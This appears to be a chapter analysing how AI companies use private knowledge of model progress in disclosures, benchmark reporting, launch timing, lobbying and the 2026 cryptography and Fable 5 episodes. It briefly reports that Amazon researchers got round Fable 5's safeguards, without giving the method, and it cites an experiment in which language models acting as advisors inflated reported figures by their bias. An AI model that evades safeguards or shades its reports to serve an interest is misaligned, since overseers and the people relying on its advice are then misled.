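Real companies do seem to delay bad news. *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?* (Kothari, Shu and Wysocki, 2009) found that share prices reacted more strongly to bad announcements than to good ones, as you would expect if managers released good news early and let bad news accumulate. Outsiders are also less suspicious of silence than the theory requires. In the laboratory experiments of *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people who received no report consistently overestimated the number the other player was hiding.

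Grossman and Milgrom also assumed that outsiders can check what a company publishes. How easily they can do this varies a lot in AI research, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026). If a model finds an attack that runs in a few hours, the company can hand over the code and anyone can watch it recover a key. A theoretical speed-up is harder to confirm. A computer-checked proof helps, but an expert still has to check that the theorem as written is the one that matters.

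Dye's model doesn't explain why AI developers sometimes keep quiet about their strongest results. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) assumes that publishing harms the company, for instance because rivals learn from the announcement. If everyone knows the company is informed and publishing lowers its value by 10 points, it stays silent about results below 20. The company still hides only weak results. It would hide strong ones only if the harm rose steeply with quality, as it can when the result is a new way of breaking into computers. Silence could then mean that the result is very weak or very strong, and outsiders wouldn't know whether to raise or lower their estimate.

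### Launch dates

Companies often release models within a day or so of a competitor, but the timing alone doesn't show that they did so deliberately. The 29 frontier releases that Borri and colleagues studied fell within about 500 working days. If the companies had picked those days at random, two or three pairs of releases would still have landed on the same day or on neighbouring ones.

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's developer conference. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's executives had wanted to release the model before the conference and draw attention away from Google, and that the safety staff had worked 20-hour days to finish their tests in time. People who knew the date beforehand could have inferred that OpenAI was in a hurry.

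The evidence on GPT-5.2 is more mixed. Google released Gemini 3 on 18 November 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman declared a "code red" inside OpenAI to improve ChatGPT. The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved GPT-5.2 forward from later in December, and the model came out on 11 December. OpenAI's Fidji Simo told reporters that the extra resources had helped but weren't the reason for releasing it that week. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can work on a model for months and still bring the launch forward by ten days.

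On 5 February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex within minutes of each other. TechCrunch reported that both had planned to launch at 10 a.m. Pacific time, and that Anthropic moved its release 15 minutes earlier. That suggests Anthropic had heard about OpenAI's schedule, though TechCrunch didn't explain how.

Motives are harder to show when a company announces a capability close to a financing. OpenAI released o1 on 12 September 2024 and closed a $6.6 billion funding round on 2 October, but no public document links the two dates. A company also has less reason to time a public launch for a private round than for a stock market listing, because it can show the model to a few large investors in a meeting, while small investors in a listing have only the prospectus and the news.

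OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list in the autumn of 2026, when they had to persuade investors that their businesses were growing quickly and governments that their models were safe. On 1 September OpenAI announced that its coming Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and that only trusted testers would get the most powerful of those abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Such an announcement both warns the public and advertises the product. It would have looked much the same whether OpenAI's main concern was safety or its listing, so the wording doesn't show which it was. Limiting a product that customers want costs money, so it is a better sign of real concern about safety.

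Securities law can also give a company an innocent reason for silence. In the months before a US listing, a company may keep making its usual product announcements, but statements that appear to promote the shares outside the prospectus can break the law. Lawyers therefore tell executives to say less, and outsiders should probably read less into a company's silence during this period than they usually would.

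### Which test scores to report

Companies can choose among hundreds of benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models, and outsiders rarely know which ones a company has run. Dye's model therefore applies almost exactly. A company publishes the scores above a certain level, and readers can't tell whether a missing score was bad or the test was never run.

Even a published score depends on choices that can decide which company ranks first. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported 74.9 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Two days earlier, Anthropic had reported 74.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.1. But OpenAI had run only 477 of the problems, because the other 23 didn't work reliably on its systems, and it disclosed the omission in the small print. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, it would have scored 71.5 percent and come second.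 It would presumably have solved some of them, but its 0.4-point lead was still too small to mean anything.

A company can also test many versions of a model and publish the best result. In April 2025 Meta advertised a high position for Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people vote on anonymous answers. The version that earned the position was an experimental one tuned for conversation, and the version Meta released ranked far lower. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the site before the launch. Picking the best of 27 raises the score even if the versions are equally good. If chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest of 27 will on average be about 20 points too high.

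Companies sometimes announce results from a different version of a model than the one they release. In December 2024 OpenAI said that o3 had scored just over 25 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark, when no other model had passed 2 percent. Epoch AI tested the version released in April 2025 and got about 10 percent. OpenAI had used far more computing power for its December result, and the two tests used somewhat different sets of problems, so the first number wasn't false, but it described what an unreleased system could do at great expense. The public learned only with the December announcement that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of its problems.

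People who work at these companies see the test runs that are left out of published charts. They know whether the 25 percent score was typical or the best of many attempts, and how much it cost to produce. For someone deciding whether to buy shares or write a law, that may be more useful than learning the headline figure a week early.

### Delays on safety grounds

In an early test of partial disclosure, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 in February 2019 but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full one to mass-produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, reporting that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Critics had called the delay a publicity stunt. The lack of visible misuse doesn't settle whether they were right, since the staged release was supposed to give people time to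 prepare.

Anthropic's decision not to release Claude in 2022 is better evidence that a developer can delay for reasons other than publicity. The company had a working version that spring and, according to its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), chose to use it for safety research instead. Hardly anyone knew about it, so there was no publicity to gain. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took most of the market. By then, Anthropic's employees had known for months how good such an assistant could be.

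In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described in detail two attacks that its researchers had found using Claude Mythos Preview. One was a serious attack on HAWK, a proposed system for digital signatures, and the other was a better attack on a weakened form of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. Anthropic could publish the details without compromising safety because neither attack affected any system in use, but the company's later findings were harder to handle.

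### The cryptography findings of late 2026

In late 2026 the public heard about two sets of findings within a few days of each other and often confused them. Anthropic published one set on 30 November, and Anthropic and OpenAI have kept the other secret.

Both concern public-key cryptography, which lets two computers communicate secretly without having shared a key in advance. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly with today's computers. A large quantum computer could solve the problems used in most current systems, so the US standards agency NIST has approved "post-quantum" replacements. Two of these are based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

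The published papers describe a quantum attack, found by an unreleased Claude model, on certain lattice problems. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, explains why the attack doesn't break the standards. As the lattices grow in one particular way, the attack gets harder much more slowly than experts had expected. But at the sizes in use it would take far more than 2^1000 operations, which is more than known attacks that researchers already considered hopeless. The standards also gain strength by adding more lattices of a fixed size, so the new result doesn't carry over directly. Other papers in the set support the security of lattices with less internal structure. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, likewise reported that the work weakens the mathematics only slightly.

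Anthropic sent the results to several members of the panel on 16 November, two weeks before it published them and two days before it set the price of its shares. There is no public evidence that the listing affected the publication date. Two weeks is a short time for experts to check such work, and publishing it without their assessment would have caused more alarm.

The secret findings affect cryptography that people use now. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that in the summer Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google privately told the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, that they were making much faster progress than expected on the relevant mathematics. The companies hadn't broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

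Rumours reached the public before any official statement. *Elon Musk Says Bitcoin Is Safe* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that over the last weekend of November, people online claimed an AI company had broken 2048-bit RSA, one of the most common encryption systems, and that Elon Musk wrote he had heard this "from a few people". Anthropic's lattice papers came out the following Monday, and many readers connected them to the rumour.

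On Wednesday 2 December the NSA and two other agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum systems. Its guidance listed encryption methods to remove, including some that protect ordinary websites. Eight technology companies backed the NSA's call the same day. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that even specialists struggled to judge how serious the problem was.

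Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI answered some of the questions in a joint statement on 5 December. They said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed, didn't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies had reported them promptly to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They were restricting access to the findings and wouldn't publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and planned to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their previous schedule.

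Outsiders can't check any of this, but an independent official has vouched for part of it. The NSA briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and the centre's chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the discovery was new and valid (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*).

Only unnamed sources have described what the government asked of the companies. *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post, reports that all three developers paused AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, Anthropic from October and Google from November. VandeHei also reports the request but says it is unclear whether all of them complied. In their joint statement, the two companies didn't mention a pause and endorsed the argument that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making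 the same discoveries.

Reuters' sources said that the NSA is now considering going further, by requiring security clearances for sensitive work in this area and a first look at any significant finding. Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when". Under the proposal, officials would often know about a discovery before most of the staff at the company that made it.

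One precedent for withholding a capability comes from the 1970s, when IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way to attack ciphers, while designing a national encryption standard. They kept it secret after talking to the NSA. Academics rediscovered it around 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, described what had happened in 1994 and wrote that publishing the technique would have weakened the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography. The secret lasted more than 15 years. Expecting one to last that long would be optimistic today, when two companies have found similar weaknesses within months of each other.

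### What a justified delay is worth to those who know

The case for secrecy here is strong. A software flaw usually disappears once the developer sends out a fix, but replacing the mathematics behind much of the internet takes years, and publishing the methods now would help attackers first. The delay still left a small group with very valuable knowledge. The group included staff at three companies, officials in at least two countries and probably people at the other companies that backed the NSA's call.

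Bitcoin depends on the kind of cryptography in question, so its price gives an idea of what foreknowledge could be worth. *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that bitcoin fell by more than 10 percent on Thursday 3 December, to less than $51,000. By early Saturday it was below $41,000, about half its level on 4 November, according to *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (Inquisitr, 2026). Someone who sold $100,000 of bitcoin short on 4 November would have made about $50,000 by then. Shares in cybersecurity companies rose at the same time.

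The secret was worth less than these figures suggest. Bitcoin must have cost about $82,000 on 4 November and about $57,000 just before Thursday's fall, so roughly three fifths of the drop came before the market had fully reacted to the warning. Rumours may explain some of that earlier decline, and ordinary market movements the rest. Anyone who read the NSA's warning on Wednesday evening could apparently still have made close to 30 percent by Saturday without knowing anything confidential.

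An insider might also have made the wrong bet, because people who knew the findings knew there was no immediate threat and could reasonably have expected bitcoin to recover quickly from any scare. Even the companies didn't control the date, since the NSA issued its warning sooner than they had expected. There is no public evidence that anyone traded on the findings. If someone did, the CFTC's fraud rule could apply, since it covers bitcoin as well as event contracts.

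Companies can keep a new capability secret and still limit how much insiders exploit it. They can record who knows and when each person was told, and forbid those people to trade the assets whose prices are most likely to move. They can also give regulators the discovery dates they withhold from the public. Regulators need those dates to compare suspicious trades with what the traders might have known.

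CIRG asked AI companies to share which systems they tried to break, which ones resisted and how much effort they spent on each. This would also help reduce selective reporting. If a company publishes only its successful attacks, others have to guess about the systems it doesn't mention. Publishing failed attacks would help defenders a good deal without helping attackers, though it would also hint at which systems the company had managed to break.

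### Public forecasts by insiders

Executives and staff also influence what people expect by making predictions, which, unlike test scores, nobody can check at the time. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed uncheckable claims of this kind in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). Suppose the true pace of AI progress is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely. A chief executive knows the number and wants the public to act as if it were 10 points higher. The public knows about this bias. Each side does worse the further the public's response is from the one that side wants.

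The executive can't credibly give the exact number, because the public would subtract 10, the executive would then add another 10, and so on. At best the public learns whether progress is "slow" or "fast", and the executive will say "fast" for anything above 30. In general, with a bias of b points, the dividing line is at

50 − 2b.

If the bias is 25 points or more, the public learns nothing. Real executives care about their reputations and speak more than once, but this result explains why a vague prediction from an interested party carries so little information.

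Critics say alarming forecasts serve the companies' own interests. A company that predicts AI will soon do half of office work is also telling investors that its product may be worth half of office salaries. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was scaring people into supporting rules that would hurt smaller competitors.

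In a May 2025 Axios interview about job losses, Dario Amodei said that the producers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming". Thirteen current and former employees of frontier developers made a related argument in the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They wrote that the companies had substantial nonpublic information about their systems' capabilities and risks, but only weak obligations to share it with governments. If insiders said nothing publicly, a few people would still know what was coming, and everyone else would be less prepared.

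At least some of these executives held their views before they had a company to promote. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, so he probably did not invent the fear to raise money. He may still mention it more often when doing so is useful.

The defence is most convincing when insiders have seen something relevant that the public hasn't. On 27 August 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Five days later OpenAI announced Astra's "critical" rating. People at OpenAI had presumably seen strong test results when the company signed the letter, so the warning probably rested partly on evidence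 that readers didn't have. Some of the companies also sell security products. The forecast will be hard to score even afterwards, because the predicted attacks become less likely if the warning leads people to fix their systems.

Predictions with a date and a number are easier to judge.

| Who and when | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, then working part-time at Google, 2016 | AI will read scans better than radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, so hospitals should stop training them | Hospitals still needed more radiologists in 2025, when Hinton said he had spoken too broadly |
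| Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90 percent of code in three to six months | Not true of the software industry by September 2025; Amodei said in October that it was true inside Anthropic |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise US unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years | Unemployment was far below 10 percent in late 2026, but the period runs until 2030 |
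| Altman, June 2025 | 2026 will probably bring systems that can work out novel insights | Correct: the faster 3SUM algorithm is one example |

Four well-known forecasts are a poor sample, since people remember the striking ones. Todd's larger comparison found company leaders only slightly too optimistic. But the pattern in the table makes sense, because Altman was predicting what a model would be able to do, and he could see his own company's research. Hinton and Amodei were predicting what hospitals and employers would do with the technology, which depends on regulation, habit and cost, and people inside AI companies have no special knowledge of those.

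Amodei's forecast about code was right about the direction of change but wrong about the timing. Anthropic's engineers were among the first to hand most of their programming to AI, and other companies took longer to follow than his experience there suggested. Investors who relied on his six-month timeline would have acted too early, but dismissing the forecast as salesmanship would have meant missing a real change.

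## How private knowledge of AI progress is used to influence regulation

Lawmakers depend on AI companies' predictions even more than investors do, because few lawmakers can test a model themselves and a law takes months or years to pass. In a September 2022 paper that Time magazine published the following year, OpenAI argued to the European Union officials drafting the AI Act that a general-purpose model such as GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. OpenAI had finished pretraining the much stronger GPT-4 that August but didn't release it until March 2023, so the officials were deciding how to treat general-purpose AI with a two-year-old model as their example.

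There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to mislead them, and it may have been right about GPT-3. OpenAI got only part of what it wanted. The final law doesn't treat general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, but lawmakers added separate duties for the developers of these models after ChatGPT came out.

### What a company can do with what it knows

Many AI laws apply only above a threshold, often set by the number of operations used to train a model. Suppose legislators want to cover any model that could help a beginner attack a power grid, and believe that training one takes 10^26 operations. A company's researchers have found a way to train one with a fifth of that. If the company recommends a threshold of 10^26, its next model will be exempt, and the legislators won't find out until it is on sale.

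A partial example comes from California in 2024, when legislators were debating a bill with a threshold of 10^26 training operations. OpenAI kept its o1 model secret for most of that year, and outsiders heard only rumours. o1 improved its answers partly by reasoning for longer after a user asked a question, and a training threshold doesn't count those operations. But OpenAI opposed the whole bill, so it doesn't seem to have been trying to get a threshold that would exempt o1.

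Companies also tell lawmakers how near a danger is. In May 2023 Sam Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". Senators listening to him had no way to tell whether he had learned something about the models or about regulators, or whether OpenAI's interests had changed.

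Finally, a company can act before lawmakers know they have a decision to make. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public saw what it could do. Once millions of people use a product, regulators have to take it away from them, which is harder than setting conditions in advance.

Most lobbying doesn't draw on private knowledge of AI progress. A reasonable test is whether a lobbyist who knew only public facts could have made the same argument equally well. Such a lobbyist could argue just as well that a bill will drive start-ups out of the state, but not that a company's next model will lack a particular capability.

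### What a lawmaker can believe

Crawford and Sobel's 1982 model of uncheckable claims explains why executives' forecasts carry so little information. It also applies to a company advising a legislature.

Let ω be the right amount of freedom for AI companies, from 0 (almost everything banned) to 1 (no rules), with every value equally likely. The company knows ω. The legislature doesn't, and chooses a policy a. The company would like the policy to be higher than ω by b, its bias, and the legislature knows this. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the policy and the one it wants:

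legislature's loss = (a − ω)²

company's loss = (a − ω − b)²

Suppose b = 0.1. As with forecasts, legislators can't believe an exact number, but they can believe the company if it says only whether ω is below or above 0.3. The legislature then chooses the middle of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". If ω is exactly 0.3, the company wants a policy of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both, so it doesn't care which it says. It prefers 0.15 when ω is below 0.3 and 0.65 when ω is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie.

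A dividing line at 0.5 wouldn't work. The two policies would then be 0.25 and 0.75, and a company that knew ω was 0.45 would want 0.55. That is closer to 0.75, so it would say "above" and the legislature would stop believing it. In general the line t has to satisfy

t + b = ½ × [t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

So the company can say nothing credible when its bias, b, is 0.25 or more, but it can be more precise when b is smaller. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, calculate that an expert can credibly distinguish up to four ranges when b is 0.04, and seven when it is 0.01. Each range is 4b longer than the one below it. The most precise statements are therefore the ones furthest from what the company would like to be true, which fits the intuition that an admission against interest tells you more.

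The company doesn't get a more lenient law on average. With b = 0.1, the policy is 0.15 30% of the time and 0.65 the other 70%, which averages 0.5, the same as if the legislature knew ω. But the law fits the facts less well. The legislature's average loss is about 0.031, compared with zero if it knows ω and 0.083 if it hears nothing. The company's average loss is also higher, at about 0.041 instead of the 0.010 it would be if legislators could rely on the company to tell the exact truth.

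So a company that gets weaker rules by exploiting private knowledge must be relying on something outside the model. Most likely, legislators underestimate the company's bias, b. If they thought b was zero, the company could add 0.1 to nearly every number it reported and get exactly the policy it wanted. Another possibility is that legislators don't know there is a question to ask.

The theory may also underestimate how much experts reveal. Hasani Balyani and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which people often revealed more than the theory predicts. When they put language models in the expert's role, most stated the true number plus their bias, which a listener who knew the bias could subtract. Laboratory subjects, however, have much less money at stake in being vague than people at an AI company with a trillion-dollar valuation.

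### Rival experts and evidence that others can check

One remedy for biased advice is a second opinion. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2008) surveys the research on when this helps. If two fully informed experts speak in turn about a single question, the legislature never learns the whole truth, but it always gains from hearing both when their biases point in opposite directions. A hearing with two AI companies that both want weaker rules is therefore a poor check, and one with a company and an informed critic would be better.

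When a legislature faces several questions at once, such as how dangerous a model is and how much a rule would cost, it can in theory learn everything that two perfectly informed experts know, however biased they are. It can rely on each expert for the part of the problem where that expert has no reason to mislead it. This result no longer holds if the experts' own information contains errors, as it surely does in AI.

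Repeated dealings also give an adviser a reason to be accurate, provided that legislators can find out afterwards whether the advice was right. But an adviser with bad intentions can be accurate for years and then mislead legislators before the vote that matters most.

Evidence changes the situation more than extra talk does. Gentzkow and Kamenica restate a result that when experts can withhold proof but can't fake it, the full truth comes out if, whatever it is, at least one of them wants it known. But in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts found that competition generally isn't enough when the decision maker is unsophisticated or badly informed, and may not be necessary otherwise.

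Legislators, like investors, can assume the worst about a missing test score only if they know that the company ran the test. This makes independent testing valuable. Valsecchi describes a related result in which an expert becomes more truthful when the decision maker has some information of their own.

### Company positions on state laws

California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required safety plans for models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train, and let the state sue over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The letter from OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, made arguments that required no knowledge of unreleased models: the bill would slow innovation and push talent out of California, and such rules should be federal.

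Anthropic asked for amendments to California's SB 1047, including removing a proposed state agency and most enforcement that could take place before any harm. Legislators accepted many of them, and Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic's influence here looks more like expertise than private knowledge, since the company was drawing on its experience of testing models, but it had already published the outline of its approach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a threshold based on size and cost would miss dangerous smaller models.

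In September 2025, California governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which centres on disclosure. Anthropic had endorsed the bill three weeks earlier, while OpenAI had urged him to let companies comply with federal or European arrangements instead. Anthropic was already doing much of what SB 53 requires, so supporting it cost the company little. Companies know better than legislators how much a rule will cost them. This is probably the most common kind of private knowledge in lobbying, though it has nothing to do with how fast AI is improving.

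New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Technology companies lobbied hard, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result. The lobbying seems to have worked, but there is no public evidence that it depended on private knowledge of future models.

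### Federal pre-emption

Many companies would prefer one federal law that overrides state laws (pre-emption). In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for relief from state rules in exchange for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Two months later, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill.

Foreknowledge could have mattered a great deal here. Someone who expects gradual progress may see a ten-year ban as a cautious pause, while someone who expects AI to outperform most experts within three years would expect the ban to cover the whole period in which the rules would matter. A company that expected such rapid progress would have had a real advantage if its lobbyist encouraged others to expect gradual progress.

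In June 2025, Amodei argued in the New York Times that AI was advancing too fast for a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

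AI companies and their investors also paid to influence who would write the laws. The largest committees are super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The figures below come from announcements and press reports up to February 2026, before most of the campaign, so they aren't final totals.

| Committee | Money | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others | $125 million raised or pledged in 2025 | One national framework; against strict state laws |
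| Meta's own committees | $65 million | For state candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | $20 million from Anthropic | For AI safeguards; against overriding state laws without strong federal ones |

On these figures, the side that wanted lighter state regulation had more than nine times what Anthropic gave to the other side, though Public First Action was also raising money elsewhere. The sums are weak evidence about the role of private knowledge. Leading the Future's first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Its early advertisements attacked his past work at the data company Palantir, a subject unrelated to the capabilities of unreleased models.

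Foreknowledge could affect an executive's decision to spend money on elections. An executive who expects next year's models to alarm voters has a reason to fund friendly candidates this year. But an executive who simply dislikes regulation would make the same donations, so the donations alone don't show that someone acted on foreknowledge.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026, private findings about a model led directly to government action. Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on Tuesday 9 June. Mythos 5 went to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work, while Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, was available to anyone. By Friday night the US government had forced both offline.

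A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government about the release of Fable 5 several times beforehand and heard no objection (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026)). In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before launch without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that gets round the safeguards for a wide range of hacking tasks.

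Trust between the administration and Anthropic was already low. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the fullest account, reports that the administration had approved 111 organisations to receive Mythos, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. According to the Washington Post, the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable came out.

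Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, as well as its supplier and competitor. That week Amazon's researchers found a way round some of Fable's safeguards, and the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that he also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's best models.

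Axios reports that at least five companies besides Amazon contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, but does not name them. A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* (2026), also describes Jassy as one of several technology leaders who raised concerns.

The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday's events. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", which the caller did not detail. The Decoder instead links the 90-minute deadline to the formal letter, which arrived at 5:21 p.m. Either deadline would have passed before the models went offline at about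 10 p.m.

According to Fortune (2026), David Sacks, by then an outside adviser to the administration, wrote that officials had asked Amodei to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Anthropic argued at the time that the bypass was simple and that other models could do the same things. These accounts could both be true, since Anthropic may have refused to withdraw the model over a finding it considered trivial without realising how seriously officials took it.

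The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national could use the models. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign staff. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that when Amodei called Lutnick to say the letter effectively required a complete shutdown, Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because the legal powers it relied on weren't designed for publicly available AI systems.

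### What Amazon had found

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried could reproduce the exploit, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5.

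Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal at stake. But Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Other security experts made a similar point in an open letter.

The government's case is harder to assess because it hasn't published its evidence. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests. Nusca (2026), in *Anthropic rushes to put out its latest fire in Washington*, relays a report that officials had come to doubt that the safeguards were as secure as Anthropic had suggested. A person familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic had been "overly confident", and that the order would never have been issued if the company had moved to fix the problem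 or pause access.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington that weekend. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) rejected its first fixes as inadequate, according to the US official. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations, which Lutnick called "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the old ones were that strong, it is hard to see why the model had to be taken down.

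| Party | What it knew by Friday 12 June | What it apparently didn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | How the safeguards worked, Amazon's finding, and that other models could do much the same | How seriously officials took the finding, until that day |
| Amazon | Its own test results, and almost certainly the tension between Anthropic and the government | Whether its warning would lead to a ban |
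| US government | The release date, earlier safeguard tests, and the warnings from Amazon and others | How far the result exceeded what other models could do, unless its own tests had shown this |
| Public | Anthropic's published description of the models | Amazon's finding and the talks, until the order came out |

Amazon's warning counts as private knowledge because nobody outside could have given it. It wasn't necessarily improper, since governments want companies to report dangers and Amazon told Anthropic first. Amazon's motives are unclear. It competes with Anthropic, but it had also invested at least $13 billion in the company, which was preparing to list its shares. A ban that threatened the listing would have cost Amazon money as well as hurting a rival. An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks.

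Others could check the finding, which in theory should have helped. Officials most needed a comparison with weaker models, but the company offering one had the most to lose, so they had reason to discount it. A tester with the report and access to GPT-5.5 could still have checked the comparison directly. The NSA already wanted export controls, so Amazon's report may have been more an opportunity to issue the order than the reason for it.

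The dispute also led Anthropic to promise designated officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and quick notice of serious jailbreaks. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the risk of another shutdown would have been a concern for the company's listing.

Other companies had to guess what the episode meant for them. An official had told The Information that the government was unlikely to extend the controls to other developers. But by 3 July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold while the company had daily technical talks with officials. A source told Axios that OpenAI hadn't been able to see what Anthropic and the White House were discussing.

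### Companies that lose, and staff who disagree

A company can know its model well and still misjudge the politics, and companies often misjudge both. Anthropic knew more about Fable 5 than anyone else and still lost it for nearly three weeks. OpenAI didn't foresee how popular ChatGPT would be, so it could hardly have planned its lobbying around that popularity. The companies also contradict one another in public. A senator who heard OpenAI and Anthropic on state AI laws in 2025 heard experts who disagreed, roughly as the theory recommends, and a proposed ten-year ban on such laws ended up with one vote in its favor.

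In the well-documented fights over state laws and pre-emption, money, ordinary business arguments and politicians' own views seem enough to explain the outcomes. That doesn't show that private knowledge is harmless, because lawmakers can't respond to what they haven't been told. Critics would worry most about cases where a company says nothing and no bill is proposed, and these are hard to count.

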